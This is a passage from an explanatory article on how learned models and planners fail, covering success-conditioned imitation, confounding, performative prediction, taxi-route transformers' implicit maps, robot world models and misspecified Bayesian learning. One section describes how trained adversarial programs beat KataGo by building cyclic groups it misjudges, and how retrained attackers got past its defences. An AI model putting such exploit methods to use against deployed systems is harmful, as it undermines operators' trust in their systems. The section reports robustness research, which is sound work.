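In one test, the agent chooses between two slot machines. In one version, the better machine pays out 90% of the time and the other 10%, but only a tenth of the recorded pulls used the better one, so 1,000 pulls include about 90 wins from each machine. A network that copies the winning pulls will use both machines equally and win half the time, whereas the new method came close to 90%. On a simulated frozen lake, where the agent often slips sideways, both methods performed about equally well when the records came from a fairly good player, and the new method did better when the records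 were worse. The new method still can't reliably combine the good parts of different runs.

### Can copying success make things worse?

Winning half the time is poor when 90% is possible, but it is better than the recorded pulls, which won only 18% of the time. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) proves that this kind of improvement is guaranteed if "success" is defined in the right way.

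Suppose each run either succeeds or fails, and the new policy exactly copies the actions of the successful runs. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the probability of eventual success if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then carries on as before. Russo defines the *action influence* at that state as

$$\mathcal{I}(s) = \left(\frac{\text{standard deviation of } Q(s,a)}{\text{average of } Q(s,a)}\right)^2,$$

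where both quantities are taken over the old policy's choice of action. It is zero if the old policy always did the same thing or if its choice made no difference to the chance of success.

For the slot machines, the average is 0.18 and the standard deviation 0.24, so the action influence is 1.78. This exactly matches the relative increase in the success rate, from 18% to 50%. In tasks with several steps, the relative improvement from any state is at least as large as the action influence there. The influence also equals the size of the change in the policy, measured by the χ² divergence. A developer can therefore compare the old and new policies without new runs, and if the policy has hardly changed, conclude that it has hardly improved.

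When the influence is small, copying success changes the policy far too little. Russo's example has two machines that pay out 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, and an old policy that uses them equally. The influence is 0.0001, and copying success raises the success rate from 50% to 50.005%. Always using the better machine would give 50.5%, so the method achieves 1% of the possible gain. Repeating the process with fresh runs helps, but it would take about 230 rounds before the agent used the better machine 99% of the time.

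Russo attributes the failures in random environments to a success criterion that doesn't match the real objective. Suppose the old policy chose the long shot half the time and the sure 10 half the time, for an average return of 5.5. If only a return of 100 counts as a success, the new policy always takes the long shot and its average falls to 1. Russo's "faithful" criterion counts each run as a success with a probability proportional to its return, so a return of 100 always counts and a return of 10 counts one time in ten. The long shot then succeeds 1% of the time and the sure 10 succeeds 10% of the time, so the new policy takes the sure 10 in 10 cases out of 11 and its average rises to 9.2.

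This explains why copying can make a policy worse, but it doesn't answer all of the earlier criticism. In the gambling game without the second gamble, a reward of 1 is a faithful criterion, because the only other result is −6. Copying success raises the average from −0.75 to −0.17, consistent with the theorem. But the agent still gambles a third of the time, so an operator who requested a return of 1 would sometimes get −6.

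A criterion that doesn't exactly match the objective can work better than one that does. Russo describes 100 machines, of which 99 usually pay close to 0 or 1, averaging 0.5, and one pays close to 0.9 nearly every time. Under the criterion that matches the objective, the share of pulls that go to the good machine rises from 1% to 1.8%. If only payouts above 0.8 count, it rises to about 3%, because the good machine nearly always pays that much and the others do so less than a third of the time. But with a threshold of 0.99, the share falls to roughly 0.2%, because the others are more likely to pay that much.

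Developers often train language models on the models' own successful answers. Adding a given word to a text always has the same result, so a model that copies the choices behind its successful answers reproduces the distribution of those answers. But in a random environment, a recorded run may have succeeded because of chance events that copying its actions cannot reproduce.

### A doctor who knows more than the model

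Luck averages out if the planner's data include failures as well as successes, but the effect of a hidden cause does not. Suppose a hospital has records of 1,000 patients, half of them severely ill. The doctor can see how ill each patient is and gives a scarce treatment mainly to the severe cases.

| Patients | Treated | Recovered | Untreated | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mildly ill | 100 | 95 (95%) | 400 | 360 (90%) |
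| Severely ill | 400 | 240 (60%) | 100 | 40 (40%) |
| All | 500 | 335 (67%) | 500 | 400 (80%) |

The treatment helps both groups. But a model whose records lack severity has only the bottom row, in which treated patients recover less often. Its predictions of 67% with treatment and 80% without are correct as long as the doctor decides who gets treatment. If the hospital instead uses the model to choose the action with the higher predicted recovery rate, it will treat nobody and only 65% of patients will recover, compared with 73.5% under the doctor and 77.5% if everyone were treated.

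*Observing* that a patient received the treatment is evidence about the patient, since 80% of the treated patients were severely ill. *Setting* the treatment, which researchers write as $do(\text{treat})$, reveals nothing about the patient. The two probabilities use the same recovery rates but weight them differently:

$$P(\text{recovery} \mid \text{treated}) = 0.2 \times 0.95 + 0.8 \times 0.60 = 0.67,$$

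$$P(\text{recovery} \mid do(\text{treat})) = 0.5 \times 0.95 + 0.5 \times 0.60 = 0.775.$$

The second calculation is called the *back-door adjustment*. It adjusts for severity, which is a *confounder* because it affects both the treatment and the outcome. The adjustment requires someone to have recorded severity and to know that it influenced the doctor's decision. If severity wasn't recorded, a million more records would only make the estimates of 67% and 80% more precise.

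### When a model's own choices count as evidence

An agent that acts repeatedly can also draw false conclusions from its own actions. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) illustrate this in *Shaking the foundations* with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows which box holds the prize always opens it. A model trained on the expert's choices and results, but not on the prize's location, learns that a prize follows whichever box is opened, which is always true for the expert. When the model chooses for itself, it picks a box at random and then predicts a prize with certainty, although the real chance is one half.

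The researchers call this a *self-delusion*. Their second example, which has five slot machines, shows the effect over many steps. The best machine pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. A noisy expert chooses the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. If an observer sees the expert choose machine 3, the odds that machine 3 is the best rather than any one of the others should rise by a factor of six. If that pull doesn't pay out, the odds should then fall by a factor of three.

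A model that treats its own choices like the expert's makes both adjustments, so a failed pull doubles the odds it gives to the machine that just failed. In one published run, such a model chose machine 3 in 19 of 20 rounds and won only five times, although machine 1 was the best. Models of this kind settled on a wrong machine in two of the three runs. The remedy is to ignore the choice and learn only from its result, so that a failed pull divides the odds by three and a win multiplies them by three. In three runs with this rule, the model mostly chose machine 1 by the end. Six runs are weak evidence, but the effect on the odds can be calculated without them.

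The problem is smaller when the model can infer from its observations what the expert knew. Ortega and colleagues argue that if this knowledge stays hidden, demonstrations alone are generally not enough to train an agent that imitates the expert. Once the agent departs from the expert's action, the recorded run can't show what would have happened next, and another run that begins with the agent's action may come from a case in which the prize was in the other box. If the expert is available during training, the problem can be solved by having the agent take its own actions while the expert reveals at each step what it would have done there.

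A version of this problem arises in language models because they continue texts whose writers knew things the texts do not mention. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that has no information about who wrote a research paper and outputs "Maxwell" as a guess. Once the name is in the text, the model continues as if Maxwell wrote the paper, because writers in the training data who named an author usually knew the name.

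### Training on the agent's own actions

Douglas and colleagues also describe a related failure in which the hidden cause is the agent's own *future* behaviour. In their example, a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win. A heart in the first round gives a 50% chance of winning whatever the player does next, and every other sequence loses.

Suppose the records come from players who choose at random. They win a quarter of the games they start with a diamond and half of those they start with a heart, so a model that copies the winners starts with a heart two thirds of the time. If it starts with a diamond, it then chooses two more, as every recorded winner who started with a diamond did. The random players won less often after a diamond because they often followed it up badly, but a diamond is the better first move for this model.

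Retraining the model on its own winning games corrects this gradually. The share of games it starts with a diamond rises from a third to a half, then to two thirds and four fifths, because the odds double each round. Douglas and colleagues prove that this process leads to an optimal policy in any task with finitely many states, actions and steps, a reward of 0 or 1 at the end, and a starting policy that gives every action some chance. The proof assumes perfect learning in each round. Two years later, Russo still lists convergence as an open question and warns that progress could stall if the policy stops trying some actions.

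In one of their small experiments, Douglas and colleagues trained a network to open a padlock with 15 switches by imitating experts who knew the code. Ten digits of the code were always the same, but the other five changed at random and the network had no information about them. Since the experts always succeeded, the network learned to predict that the lock would open once it had set the last switches. The researchers then trained it further on its own attempts, labelling the failures as failures. Their measure of delusion, which compares the predicted chance of success with the real one, fell from 1.39 to 0.18, so the network had learned to predict its failures. But it opened the lock in 17.1% of attempts, hardly more than the 16.3% before.

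Two rounds of such training raised a network's average score from 0.71 to 0.83 when it moved first in noughts and crosses against a random opponent (a win scores 1 and a draw 0.5). The theory's mismatch did not shrink consistently, but this is compatible with the proof, which shows only that it disappears eventually. The networks were tiny by current standards, and Douglas and colleagues left tests on full-scale language models to later work.

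Ortega and colleagues seem to say the opposite, warning that training a model on its own text will only confirm its delusions. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) cites several studies in which models degenerated after repeated training on generated text. The difference is whether the new data include real outcomes. The padlock network learned from attempts that someone had marked as failures. If a guess about Maxwell goes back into the training text unchecked, it looks like more evidence.

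The same applies in the hospital. If the model assigned the treatment at random, its new records would show recovery rates of 77.5% with treatment and 65% without, which correctly reflect the effect of giving or withholding it. But if the model withheld the treatment from everyone, it would collect no new evidence about it and could go on withholding it indefinitely.

### The Lucas critique

In the hospital, the biology of the disease stayed the same when the decision-maker changed. But people may change their behaviour in response to a new policy. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that relations estimated under one economic policy are therefore a poor guide to the effects of another, an argument known as the *Lucas critique*.

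Suppose that households spread any gain they expect evenly over ten years, and that all past tax cuts were permanent. A permanent cut of 10 billion a year is worth 100 billion over ten years, so households spend 10 billion more each year. The finance ministry's model, fitted to decades of such cuts, predicts that each billion of tax cuts raises spending by a billion, and it fits the data perfectly.

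In a slump, the ministry uses this model to plan a tax cut of 10 billion for one year only. Households expect to gain 10 billion in total and spread it over ten years, so spending rises by 1 billion. The ministry refits its model to the new kind of cut and concludes that it needs to cut taxes by 100 billion to raise spending by 10 billion. This works once, but if the ministry repeats the cut every year, households come to treat it as permanent and spending rises by 100 billion. The effect that the ministry measures has changed even though households have followed the same rule throughout.

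The usual response to the critique is to model the households' rule instead of the measured effect. Many central banks use models of this type, known as *dynamic stochastic general equilibrium* models, in which today's decisions depend on expectations about the future. According to a column on VoxEU, an economics website, these models have a similar weakness because their mathematics assumes that the distributions behind people's expectations do not shift unexpectedly. When such a shift occurs, people notice and change their plans, and perhaps also how they form expectations. The Bank of England's "supposedly structural" quarterly model broke down in the financial crisis, and the bank later replaced it.

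According to the column, it is also hard to learn quickly what has changed. In simulated data, changes to quite different parts of an economy produced nearly the same V-shaped fall and recovery, similar to that of British output in the Great Recession. A modeller may therefore know that the old relation has failed without knowing which part of the model to repair.

### Predictions that change what they predict

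A forecast can affect its own outcome even if nobody announces a new policy. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) give the example of a bank that predicts a high risk of default and therefore charges the customer a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. They call such predictions *performative*. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* traces the idea to work on economic forecasting in 1928.

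Perdomo and colleagues write $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ for the distribution of data that results when someone uses a model with parameters $\theta$. If $\ell$ is the loss, meaning the penalty for a wrong prediction, the expected loss that matters in use is

$$PR(\theta) = E_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\,[\ell(z; \theta)],$$

the *performative risk*, where $z$ is a data point. The model that minimises it is *performatively optimal*. A model is *performatively stable* if it is the best fit to the data that its own use generates, so that retraining would leave it unchanged. A model can be stable without being optimal.

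For example, suppose 4% of a bank's customers would default anyway, and each percentage point of predicted risk adds half a point to the real risk through higher interest rates. A bank that starts with a prediction of zero observes 4% defaults, retrains and predicts 4%. It then observes 6%, then 7%, then 7.5%, and approaches 8%. At 8%, the prediction is stable and matches the default rate, but half of the defaults happen only because of the bank's prediction. If the loss is the squared error for each customer, the performatively optimal prediction is zero. It's still wrong for the 4% who default anyway, but the average squared error is 0.04 instead of about 0.074.

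Retraining settles down in this example because each change in the prediction produces a smaller change in the outcome. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, gives the general condition:

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the most that the data can shift per unit change in the model's parameters. The loss must curve upwards everywhere at a rate of at least $\gamma$, and $\beta$ limits how fast its slope can change with the parameters or the data. If these assumptions hold, repeated retraining converges to a single stable model, and the gap to that model shrinks by at least a fixed proportion each round. With squared error, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are equal, so the limit on $\varepsilon$ is 1 and the bank's value of 0.5 is well below it. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) points out that convergence slows as $\varepsilon$ approaches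 the limit. The gap halves every round when $\varepsilon = 0.5$, but takes 69 rounds to halve when $\varepsilon = 0.99$.

The guarantee does not hold above the limit. If each predicted point added 1.2 points of real risk, the bank would observe default rates of 4%, 8.8%, 14.6% and 21.5%, and the rate would keep rising until every customer defaulted. A prediction of 100% would then be stable too. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) notes that the original analysis does not cover effects this strong.

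Some predictions reduce what they predict. Suppose a traffic app forecasts the number of cars per minute on a canal road, and drivers avoid the road when the forecast is high, so that the real number is 66 minus 1.2 times the forecast. A forecast of 30 would be correct. But if the app starts at 25, the real number is 36. If the app then uses each count as its next forecast, the following counts are 22.8, 38.6 and 19.6, and the error grows each time. If it instead moves its forecast only halfway towards the latest count, it goes from 25 to 30.5 and then to 29.95. Smaller steps work here because the app was overreacting. They would not help the bank with an effect of 1.2, where moving halfway still increases the gap by 10% per round.

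The condition also fails when a tiny change in the model makes the data jump. According to *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026), such jumps are common in practice because decision-makers often act only when a prediction crosses a threshold. Suppose the app can forecast only "clear" or "jammed", and every driver takes the road when the forecast is "clear" and avoids it when the forecast is "jammed". Publishing either forecast makes it wrong, so retraining makes the app alternate between the two forever.

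## Learned policies outside their training conditions

A learned policy chooses actions without first predicting their consequences, so it has no explicit model for people to check for omissions. Training can still give it an implicit model. For example, a network that predicts a taxi's next turn has to reflect in some way which streets exist. But good results in training show only that what the network learned was sufficient for the situations it met in training.

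*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives an extreme example, using a variant of Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. A program that picks a column at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move whenever that column has room. On a board with 1,000 rows, its move is legal in more than 99% of positions, so a test that counts legal moves would rate the program as nearly perfect. Once six columns are full, it makes a legal move only one time in seven.

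### Taxi rides through Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues trained *transformers*, the type of network used in language models, on taxi rides in Manhattan. Each ride consisted of an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions, and the networks learned to predict the next direction. They never received a map of the 4,580 intersections and the 9,846 streets connecting them.

The researchers built three sets of taxi rides and trained a network on each. In the first, every taxi took the shortest route. In the second, the researchers varied the street lengths at random to imitate traffic, and each taxi took the shortest route under the altered lengths. In the third, the taxis wandered at random. On new pairs of origin and destination, 96% to 99% of the three networks' routes were valid. The network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route 97% of the time.

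The researchers then forced detours. At every turn, with a fixed probability, they replaced the network's choice with another legal turn, either a random one or the one to which the network assigned the lowest probability. The destination always remained reachable. The table shows the share of valid routes at each detour rate.

| Training rides | Forced turn | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
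| Shortest routes | random | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0 | 0 |
| Shortest routes with traffic | random | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0 | 0 |
| Random walks | random | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.74 |
| Shortest routes | least likely | 0.99 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 0 | 0 |
| Shortest routes with traffic | least likely | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0 | 0 |
| Random walks | least likely | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.51 |

The shortest-route training rides averaged about 38 turns. If the test rides were about as long, roughly a third of them had at least one detour at the 1% rate. About a third of all test rides at that rate failed, which suggests that a single detour was usually enough to make a ride fail.

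This is surprising at first, because a detour leaves the taxi at an ordinary intersection with an ordinary destination, and the network could probably have found the way if the ride had started there. Only the route taken so far is new. The random walks were full of wrong turns, but no taxi in the shortest-route data had ever gone a block in the wrong direction, so training on that data didn't penalise a rule that works only after a perfect start. The same thing happens to the cloned driver who drifts towards the kerb.

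Size and amount of training don't explain why the random-walk network handled detours better than the shortest-route network, although it was much larger and had far more data. The network trained with simulated traffic was as large as the random-walk network and processed more training data in total, counting repeats, but it handled detours no better than the shortest-route network.

### One intersection, two histories

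If a network keeps track of where the taxi is, it should accept the same continuations after any two rides that reach the same intersection with the same destination. Vafa and colleagues tested this by taking pairs of such rides, sampling the network's continuations of the first and checking whether it also accepted them after the second. A network with a perfect map would pass every time. The random-walk network passed for half the pairs, the shortest-route network for 10% and the one trained with traffic for 5%.

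Earlier tests had not revealed any of this. The direction to which a network assigned the highest probability was legal nearly 100% of the time. A *probe*, a simple formula fitted to predict the taxi's current intersection from a network's internal activity, was correct more than 90% of the time for all three networks.

The researchers also drew the map implied by the random-walk network's routes. They started with the real intersections and added an imaginary street only when a route made no sense without one. This map had streets labelled north-west that ran east, and streets that would have needed flyovers. As a check, they added random errors to correct routes, at the network's own error rate, and the map drawn from those routes looked much more like Manhattan. The researchers concluded that the network was very far from recovering the true street map.

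Two networks trained to play the board game Othello showed a similar contrast between narrow and varied data. One learned from championship games and the other from artificially generated ones. When the researchers replaced 10% of the moves with random legal ones, the championship network completed only 5% of games without an illegal move, while the other completed 97%. Championship players, like taxis on the shortest route, avoid the situations a network would need to see to learn how to recover.

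### A good map and a lost position

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, re-examined the random-walk network and reached a different conclusion about its map. The network's internal activity at each layer is a list of 1,600 numbers. For every intersection, they averaged this activity over many visits and subtracted the overall average, which left a direction characteristic of that intersection. For 99.6% of intersections, the best-matching direction correctly identified the taxi's position on new rides at least 90% of the time.

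Being able to read a position from the network doesn't prove that the network uses it, so they also changed the encoded position. They chose pairs of intersections that were both one move from the same destination but required different moves to reach it. With the taxi at the first intersection, they subtracted that intersection's direction from the network's activity and added the second one's. In 93% of 200 test scenes, the network then chose the move that would have been correct at the second intersection. It never chose that move without the edit, and chose it 8% of the time when they added a random intersection's direction instead.

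The network also represents the streets. A probe could predict from the network's activity during a ride which intersection each legal move would lead to, with 89.2% accuracy at intersections not used to fit the probe. A separate part of the activity encodes the direction of the destination. When the researchers removed that part, the network still made legal moves more than 99% of the time, but the share of rides that reached destinations 18 to 32 moves away fell from 94% to 23%.

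The failures occur because the network loses track of its position. It represents 4,516 intersections mostly in 244 dimensions, so their directions overlap. The overlap is harmless while the signal for the true position is strong. When that signal weakens or other activity grows, the network may respond as if it were at another intersection and choose a move that is legal there. Many such mix-ups are harmless because intersections with the same exits tend to have similar directions, and the network can use its recent positions to recover its current one.

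The signal is weakest late in a ride that is still far from its destination. Such states are very rare in training. Beckmann and colleagues define them as states with at least 60 moves made and at least 20 remaining. They found that these made up 0.1% of the states in ordinary rides but 5.4% in the map-drawing test, where a typical destination was 32 moves from the origin instead of 9. These states accounted for 57.4% of the illegal moves in the test, so an illegal move was about 24 times as likely there as elsewhere.

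A single forced detour did not noticeably weaken the signal, but when three out of four turns were forced to be the least likely legal ones, the detours kept pushing the taxi away from its destination. In 10,000 such rides, the network stopped at the destination 63.6% of the time, made an illegal move 25.6% of the time and stopped elsewhere in the rest. Vafa and colleagues had reported 51% for this test, but their standard error implies a sample of only about 100 rides.

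To test the explanation, the researchers added the direction for the taxi's true position after every move.

| Test | Original network | With the true position added |
|---|---|---|
| Map-drawing rides without an illegal move | 91.5% | 97.3% |
| Detour rides that ended at the destination | 63.1% | 71.9% |
| Pairs of rides with consistent continuations | 52.4% | 69.1% |

Adding the correct position prevented about two thirds of the failures in the first test but only about a quarter of those in the second. Stronger edits that cleared the competing position signals just before an illegal move had a larger effect, removing 63% to 90% of the probability of an illegal move, depending on the type of failure. This is good evidence that losing track of position causes many of the illegal moves. Losing track explains fewer of the failures on detours, where more than a quarter of the rides still failed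 with the correct position added. None of these edits is a practical repair, because the researchers had to work out the true position and supply it.

Their results also show that the test with two histories largely measured how difficult the rest of the ride was. In all 146 pairs they inspected, including the 94 that failed, the network had the correct shared intersection at the end of both rides. The failures came during the continuations. When the researchers kept the same two routes but moved the destination further away, the pass rate dropped from 98% to 17%.

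### What remains open about the shortest-route networks

The two papers agree that the random-walk network copes with many detours but breaks down when they are frequent enough, and that the choice of training rides matters a great deal. They disagree about whether the breakdowns show that the map is incoherent. Many different internal faults can produce the same strange routes, so the newer paper, which examines the network's internals and intervenes on them, has the better evidence on this question.

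Beckmann and colleagues applied the same measurements to all three networks, but their defence of the random-walk network does not extend to the other two, which failed far more easily.

| Measurement | Shortest routes | With traffic | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersections identified at least 90% of the time | 12.7% | 17.1% | 99.6% |
| Next intersection predicted correctly | 23.5% | 12.2% | 89.2% |
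| Typical error when steering by the compass | 25.8° | 23.2° | 18.1° |
| Success with 75% least-likely turns | 0.0% | 0.2% | 63.1% |

The shortest-route networks seem to represent direction in a usable way, but no one has found a faithful map in them. One may still exist, because the result depends on the method used to look for it. In a separate experiment on the shortest-route network, a fitted probe identified the position 92.3% of the time, compared with 53.9% for the averaged directions. But editing the position along the probe's directions produced the intended move in only 20.5% of scenes. The position can therefore be decoded from the network, at least on ordinary rides, but the network may make little use of it.

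The two kinds of failure call for different repairs. A network that has a good map but loses track of its position might only need more training on long rides far from the destination, which Beckmann and colleagues suggest but did not test. A network that has learned only shortest routes needs to be trained on different kinds of rides.

A different training objective may also help. In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) studied networks that learn to predict several steps ahead instead of one. If the training data contain only the routes A–C–E and B–D–E, a model that also has to predict two steps ahead strengthens the link from A to D, which no route contains, because D, like C, leads to E. To counter this, they penalise the network when its prediction of its own later internal state differs from the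 state it reaches. They report fewer illegal shortcuts and more robustness to disturbances, including on the taxi data.

Beckmann and colleagues measured two smaller random-walk networks, one of which had also learned to predict its next internal state. That network represented the streets better, with 94.8% of next intersections correct compared with 81.9% for the other. Its better map made almost no difference with detours, where its success rate was 78.5% compared with 77.5%. Both did better than the large network, perhaps partly because they had trained for longer.

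### Language models and seating puzzles

Vafa and colleagues also tested general-purpose language models on puzzles about seating three people in three seats. "Ann is in seat 1 and Bob is in seat 2" leaves the same single arrangement as "Bob is in seat 2 and Cat is in seat 3", so any further statement consistent with one is consistent with the other. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues determined the seating completely, but when given two sets of clues with the same meaning, it treated them consistently in only 21% of cases.

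That figure partly reflects a strict test, which used five further statements for each pair of clue sets and counted a single disagreement as a failure. If GPT-4 judged each statement correctly 84% of the time, with independent errors, it would pass about 21% of the time. It could therefore have understood the seating but made frequent mistakes in applying that understanding, much as the taxi network does. Either way, an agent that is wrong about one statement in six would be unreliable over a long task.

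The models in this test date from 2024 or earlier, and their successors are much stronger, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems. The test design is still useful for checking whether an agent understands its environment or only knows the usual way through it. An evaluator can bring the agent to the same situation by two different routes and compare what it does next.

### A robot with weakened motors

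A wrong turn is a discrete change, and a network that was never trained on one can fail completely, whereas physical disturbances often vary in degree. *Morphology-Conditioned World Model for Cross-Embodiment Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026) examines what happens when a walking robot's motors are weaker than specified. The researchers trained a world model, QWM, on seven four-legged robots. QWM receives a description of the robot's body, including leg lengths, mass and motor strength, and the policy learns to walk entirely inside the model. For comparison, they trained a second policy without a world model and gave it the same descriptions.

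They then tested both on robots left out of training and cut the strength of every motor by 10% or 20%. The description still listed full strength, and the training had not included weaker motors. All of this took place in simulation. The figures are the average number of steps the robot kept going, up to a limit of 1,000.

| Robot | Policy | Full strength | 10% weaker | 20% weaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
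| ANYmal-D | with world model | 949 | 871 | 743 |
| ANYmal-D | without | 530 | 388 | 244 |
| Unitree Go1 | with world model | 974 | 903 | 782 |
| Unitree Go1 | without | 602 | 447 | 281 |
| Unitree B2 | with world model | 925 | 838 | 695 |
| Unitree B2 | without | 337 | 233 | 148 |

With motors 20% weaker, the policy from the world model lost between a fifth and a quarter of its running time, and the other policy lost more than half. Neither collapsed suddenly, but the tests stop at 20%, so they don't show whether the robot simply falls over beyond some point.

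The researchers attribute this to QWM's running memory of what it observes. If the legs respond more weakly than the description implies, this shows up in the observations, and the policy can adjust. The correction in the racing robot RACER had no such memory, so it could not adjust to a wet floor. The comparison policy in this test also had no memory, so the test doesn't separate the benefit of a world model from the benefit of memory. A directly trained policy with a memory might have closed some of the gap.

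With the motors at full strength, a physics simulator that had the robot's exact nominal specification made more accurate predictions than QWM, with a normalised error of 0.03 compared with 0.11. But the simulator's error rose to 0.34 with motors 10% weaker and 0.72 with motors 20% weaker, because it was still simulating full-strength motors. QWM's predictions deteriorated much less.

The policies from the world model also worked on two real robots, which completed 20 one-minute trials on flat indoor ground without a fall. Real motors and joints always differ somewhat from their specifications, so these trials also tested the policies against unmodelled effects. But the researchers did not weaken the real motors, and nobody knows how far the robots differed from their specifications.

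### An opponent who looks for untrained situations

An opponent can target a policy's weak points, unlike a detour or a worn motor. The Go program KataGo learned mainly by playing against itself and plays far better than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* describes a second program, trained specifically to beat KataGo, that found a type of position KataGo misjudges. The attack involves a *cyclic group*, a chain of stones that closes into a loop. KataGo treats the loop as safe until it is too late to prevent the attacker from capturing it.

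KataGo's model of how each move changes the board is exact, because the rules of Go determine the result. Its errors are in its learned judgment of who is winning and which moves to consider. Searching possible continuations can correct some of these errors, and each continuation examined counts as a *visit*. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the attacker won 97.3% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, enough for superhuman play. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports that the attack could still succeed at 10 million visits per move. One of its authors, an expert player, learned the attack and beat several of the strongest programs without a computer's help.

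A comment in the forum thread *Go has been un-solved* suggests why self-play had not exposed the problem. To judge whether a group is in danger, a player has to count its *liberties*, the empty points next to it. A simple way of passing these counts along a chain of stones fails when the chain forms a loop, but it would work in more than 99.9% of cases, so training would do little to replace it with a better one. The commenter was more than 70% confident that this was broadly right.

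KataGo's developers responded by starting a few tenths of a percent of its training games from positions with cyclic groups already on the board. This worked against the original attack. Researchers then trained new attackers against the improved networks.

| KataGo network | Attacker | Visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the defence | original | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| May 2023 | original | no search | about 6% |
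| December 2023 | retrained | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | retrained | 65,536 | 27% |
| May 2024 | retrained again | 65,536 | 56% |

The last row comes from *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024). Before that test, KataGo's developer had added positions from the previous attacks to the training data. The new attacker still won more than half its games, using a larger, more oblong loop. The researchers note that these differences in shape hardly matter for correct play and that humans handle all of these positions easily. So KataGo seems to have learned to defend particular kinds of loop better than loops in general. The defence did help, since no later attacker matched the original 97% win rate, and the researchers think it may have narrowed the range of attacks that work.

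The type of network does not seem to be the main cause. All the affected programs used *convolutional* networks, which process a board by combining information from neighbouring points, so the researchers trained a nearly superhuman Go program based on a transformer instead. *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that the original attack worked on it too.

KataGo has other weaknesses besides loops. *Beyond the Board*, an article by the research institute FAR.AI, describes a "gift attack" in which KataGo lets its opponent capture two stones for no apparent reason. Someone found that attack by training a program to look for it, and KataGo's record of ordinary wins would not have shown how many other weaknesses remain. The published tests end with the May 2024 network, and later versions of KataGo may be harder to beat.

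## Learning from experience with the wrong kind of model

A planner that keeps learning while it acts may discover from unexpected results what its model left out. But learning usually means choosing among the settings that the model allows. When the model is misspecified, experience can make the planner certain of a wrong setting, and its own actions can then produce data that support the mistake.

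### Certainty about the least wrong model

Suppose the canal bridge is open on 60% of mornings. The delivery robot considers only two hypotheses, that the bridge is open on 50% of mornings or on 80%. A website reports every evening whether the bridge was open that morning, so the robot finds out whichever route it took. Trying the bridge saves 9 minutes if it is open and loses 11 if it is closed, so it is worth trying if the chance that it is open exceeds 55%.

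At first the robot gives both hypotheses the same probability, so it estimates a 65% chance that the bridge is open. It therefore takes the bridge and saves a minute per trip on average. Each open morning multiplies the odds of the 80% hypothesis against the 50% one by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and each closed morning multiplies them by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. After 60 open mornings and 40 closed ones, the odds are about 4,700 to 1 in favour of 50%. The robot now avoids the bridge every day and loses the minute it used to save. The 80% hypothesis describes the bridge less accurately but would have led to the right decision.

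The statistician Robert Berk described the general pattern in 1966. Under misspecification, a Bayesian learner's beliefs concentrate on the available models that are closest to the truth in *relative entropy*. If $p(y)$ is the true probability of an observation $y$ and $q(y)$ the probability that a model gives it, the relative entropy is

$$K = \sum_y p(y)\,\ln\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}.$$

It is zero if the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. For the bridge, it is 0.0201 for the 50% hypothesis and 0.1046 for the 80% hypothesis. On average, each morning adds the difference, 0.0845, to the logarithm of the odds, so after 100 mornings the odds are $e^{8.45}$ to 1, or about 4,700 to 1, as before. Enough data will make the learner nearly certain of the closer model, however small the difference between the two.

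Relative entropy measures how well a model predicts the observations. It takes no account of which errors affect the planner's decisions.

### When actions determine the data

The robot's choice of route had no effect on what the website reported. More often, a planner learns mainly about the actions it takes. *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2014) extends Berk's result to this case. Write $\sigma(x)$ for the share of the time that an agent takes action $x$, $Q(y \mid x)$ for the true probability of outcome $y$ after that action, and $Q_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability under a model with parameters $\theta$. For a single agent, the distance between the model and the truth is then

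$$K(\sigma, \theta) = \sum_x \sigma(x) \sum_y Q(y \mid x)\,\ln\frac{Q(y \mid x)}{Q_\theta(y \mid x)}.$$

The agent's behaviour is a *Berk–Nash equilibrium* if it is optimal given the agent's beliefs and those beliefs include only models with the lowest $K$ for that behaviour. The beliefs therefore have to justify the actions, and the data from the actions have to fit those beliefs at least as well as any others the agent considers possible, but the beliefs can still be false. An action the agent never takes has a weight of zero, so data can't correct the agent's beliefs about it.

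Esponda and Pouzo prove that if the behaviour of agents who learn this way settles down, it settles on a Berk–Nash equilibrium, but not that it always settles down.

In one of their examples, a seller without competitors can charge a price of 2 or 10. It sells 34 units on average at the lower price and 2 at the higher, so its average revenue is 68 or 20. The seller correctly assumes that average sales are $a - b \times \text{price}$. The true values are $a = 42$ and $b = 4$, but the seller only considers values of $a$ from 33 to 40 and $b$ from 3 to 3.5.

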